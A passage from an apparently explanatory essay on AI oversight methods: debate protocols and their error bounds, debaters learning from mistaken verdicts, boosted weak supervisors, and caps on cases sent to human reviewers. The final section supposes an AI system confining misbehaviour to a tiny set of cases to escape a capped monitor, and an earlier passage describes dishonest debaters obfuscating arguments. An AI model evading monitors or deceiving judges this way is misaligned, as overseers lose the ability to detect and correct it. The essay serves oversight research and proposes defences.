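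Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 of them qualify. One false statement among the 50 is enough to reverse the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it only 2% of the time. With a strict enough limit on sensitivity, Alice loses even if all 50 statements are true. Li and colleagues consider this natural, since an argument built on many imprecise human judgements shouldn't depend on any one of them.

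Majority votes are a simple case because all the supporting papers matter equally. For other ways of combining sub-claims, Bob solves an optimisation problem:

1. Give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more.
2. Consider every set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all the answers in it were reversed. The weights in each such set must add up to at least 1.
3. Among all weightings that satisfy this, find the one with the smallest total. Call that total ρ.
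4. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, pick each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

If Alice's conclusion is false, the false answers form one of the sets in step 2. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, without having to know which answers are false. With 400 supporting papers out of 600, each of the 400 gets a weight of 1/100, so ρ = 4. With 50 out of 99, each of the 50 gets a weight of 1, so ρ = 50. Bob's weighting sets a minimum weight for every set of false answers that could change the conclusion, whereas a smooth booster's cap sets a maximum weight for small sets.

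The debate then repeats the procedure on the chosen sub-claim. After d levels, a human judges a single question, and if the original claim is false, Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this probability is at least 1/64, so about 290 runs reduce the chance of missing a false claim to 1%. If every claim had 600 sub-claims, checking the whole argument would take 216 million human judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions must ask on the order of ρᵈ questions.

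Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced an earlier protocol for the same class of problems. Bob assigns a probability to each sub-claim, and Alice has to point out one that is too high or too low. The protocol was a response to "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into pieces so hard that neither side can find the flaw. Its guarantee is an average over a distribution of questions, so it has the same reference-distribution problem. If debates give the wrong answer to 1% of those questions, they may give the wrong answer to 20% of a selection with a density of 5%. The newer guarantee holds for each question separately.

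Li and colleagues assume the final human answers are correct, but their bound also indicates how many mistakes the method could withstand. With one level and ρ = 4, at least 25% of the runs on a false claim end at a false answer, and Alice can win every run only if the judge is wrong on all of those. This minimum error rate falls to 6.25% with two levels and about 1.6% with three.

If, as before, the judge errs on 1% of reference questions and the final questions have a density of 5%, the judge's error rate on the final questions could be as high as 20%. That would still be too low to protect a false claim in a one-level debate, but it could be enough with two levels. With three levels, the judge's error rate on reference questions would have to be below about 0.08% to rule out protecting a false claim. Mistakes can also make Alice lose a run on a true claim, so a single loss would no longer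 prove that a claim is false.

### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

These results concern whether a debate reaches the right verdict. The verdicts also train the debaters, and a few mistaken ones can do disproportionate damage to that training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the correct answers or how the judge decides, and who have to learn from one verdict per round. Its results on faulty verdicts assume that the two debaters cooperate.

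Let d be the worst-case number of mistakes the best learning strategy makes when the judge is never wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some problems, every strategy makes on the order of d × k mistakes in the worst case when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each example, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus smaller terms.

The proof uses a single yes/no question and a list of 4d possible arguments. If the right answer is "yes", exactly one argument on the list convinces the judge, and if it is "no", none does. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so with a faultless judge they finish the list in 2d rounds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" until then, they make d mistakes.

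Now an adversary changes the first k "yes" verdicts to "no". To rule out an argument, the debaters have to try it more than k times. With d = 5 and k = 10, there are 20 arguments, and the proof gives an average of about 50 mistakes over 200 rounds, so corrupting at most 5% of the verdicts makes the debaters wrong about 25% of the time. So few corruptions are enough because "no" verdicts are common and give little information, while a single genuine "yes" would settle the question.

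A second example works even if the adversary doesn't react to the debaters. The correct answer is the same in every round, and an honest verdict matches it three quarters of the time, whichever arguments the debaters use. In a random third of the rounds, the verdict is always wrong. The correct answer therefore appears in 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the verdicts, so they carry no information about it. If the debaters had received the labels directly and a third of those were wrong, a majority vote would soon have revealed the answer.

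Corrupted verdicts do limited damage. If debaters can learn a problem from a faultless judge with at most d mistakes, a randomised strategy from Lechner and colleagues makes at most 16dk mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the best learner for a faultless judge and decides each answer by majority vote. Each verdict goes to only one copy, chosen at random, so a corrupted verdict affects only that copy.

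### Boosting weak supervisors

Another approach is to improve the supervisor. In research on "weak-to-strong generalisation", a small language model labels the training data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a form of AdaBoost to combine several small models into a better supervisor.

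They gave a weight to every token (a word or part of a word) in the correct answers to a set of questions. In each round, they trained a small model on tokens drawn according to these weights. The small models then jointly answered further questions, and they trained a larger model on those answers.

Agrawal and colleagues' update does not cap the weights. If a model's weighted error is e and the original model's error before training is e₀, the weight of each missed token grows by a factor of (1 − e)/e × e₀/(1 − e₀) before rescaling. With e₀ = 40% and e = 30% in every round, the factor is about 1.56. By the fifth round, a token that every model has missed counts about 5.9 times as much as one that every model has got right. They used at most five rounds, so the weights had little time to grow. A much longer run could give a wrong answer in the training data the same kind of influence that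 the mislabelled email had under AdaBoost.

The gains were modest but consistent. The small models had 3 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the student answered correctly.

| Test questions | One small supervisor | Boosted supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (science), similar to the training questions | 56.7% | 58.7% |
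| ARC, harder than the training questions | 45.4% | 46.7% |
| QuaRTz (cause and effect), similar | 85.0% | 88.1% |
| QuaRTz, harder | 83.3% | 85.7% |

These results don't show how a cap would have changed the outcome. The small models learned from the datasets' own answers, so there was little label noise for a cap to guard against. And no reweighting of easy questions, capped or not, can put weight on a kind of hard question that the collection lacks.

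Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data had shifted from what the supervisors learned on, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the strong model less accurate than its supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much to rely on each of several supervisors while it trains the strong model, and it gave more weight to the more accurate ones. It beat the alternatives by over 30% on shifted data. RAVEN weights supervisors rather than examples, so it can help when some supervisors remain reliable after the shift, but not when all of them fail on the same questions.

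### What a cap would keep from the overseer

A cap on the cases shown to an overseer limits useful selection as well as harmful selection. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in one case out of 100,000, and a monitoring program picks 1,000 cases for a person to review. If the selection has a density of 5%, on average at most 0.02% of the reviewed cases can be bad, or 0.2 cases per review. If the cases are drawn independently, the reviewer would see no misbehaviour at least four times out of five. Without a cap, a good monitor could fill the review with bad cases.

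An AI system that wanted to avoid detection would therefore confine its misbehaviour to a very small set of cases. The blind sets that limit every capped booster arise by chance or from gaps in the weak rules, but here an adversary could choose the set. Lowering κ makes such a set easier to expose but weakens the guarantee about the judge. If the judge has a 1% error rate, a density of 1% allows every verdict on the selected cases to be wrong.

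Overseers could review two separate streams of cases. The first would be capped or purely random, which keeps the judge close to the conditions under which the error rate was measured. The second would contain the most suspicious-looking cases, without a cap. The measured error rate can't be assumed to hold for the second stream, so a slower and more expert panel would have to recheck a sample of the judge's verdicts on it, as in Irving's first suggestion for estimating ε. The panel would also have to repeat this as the AI system changes, because further training can shift the induced distribution again.
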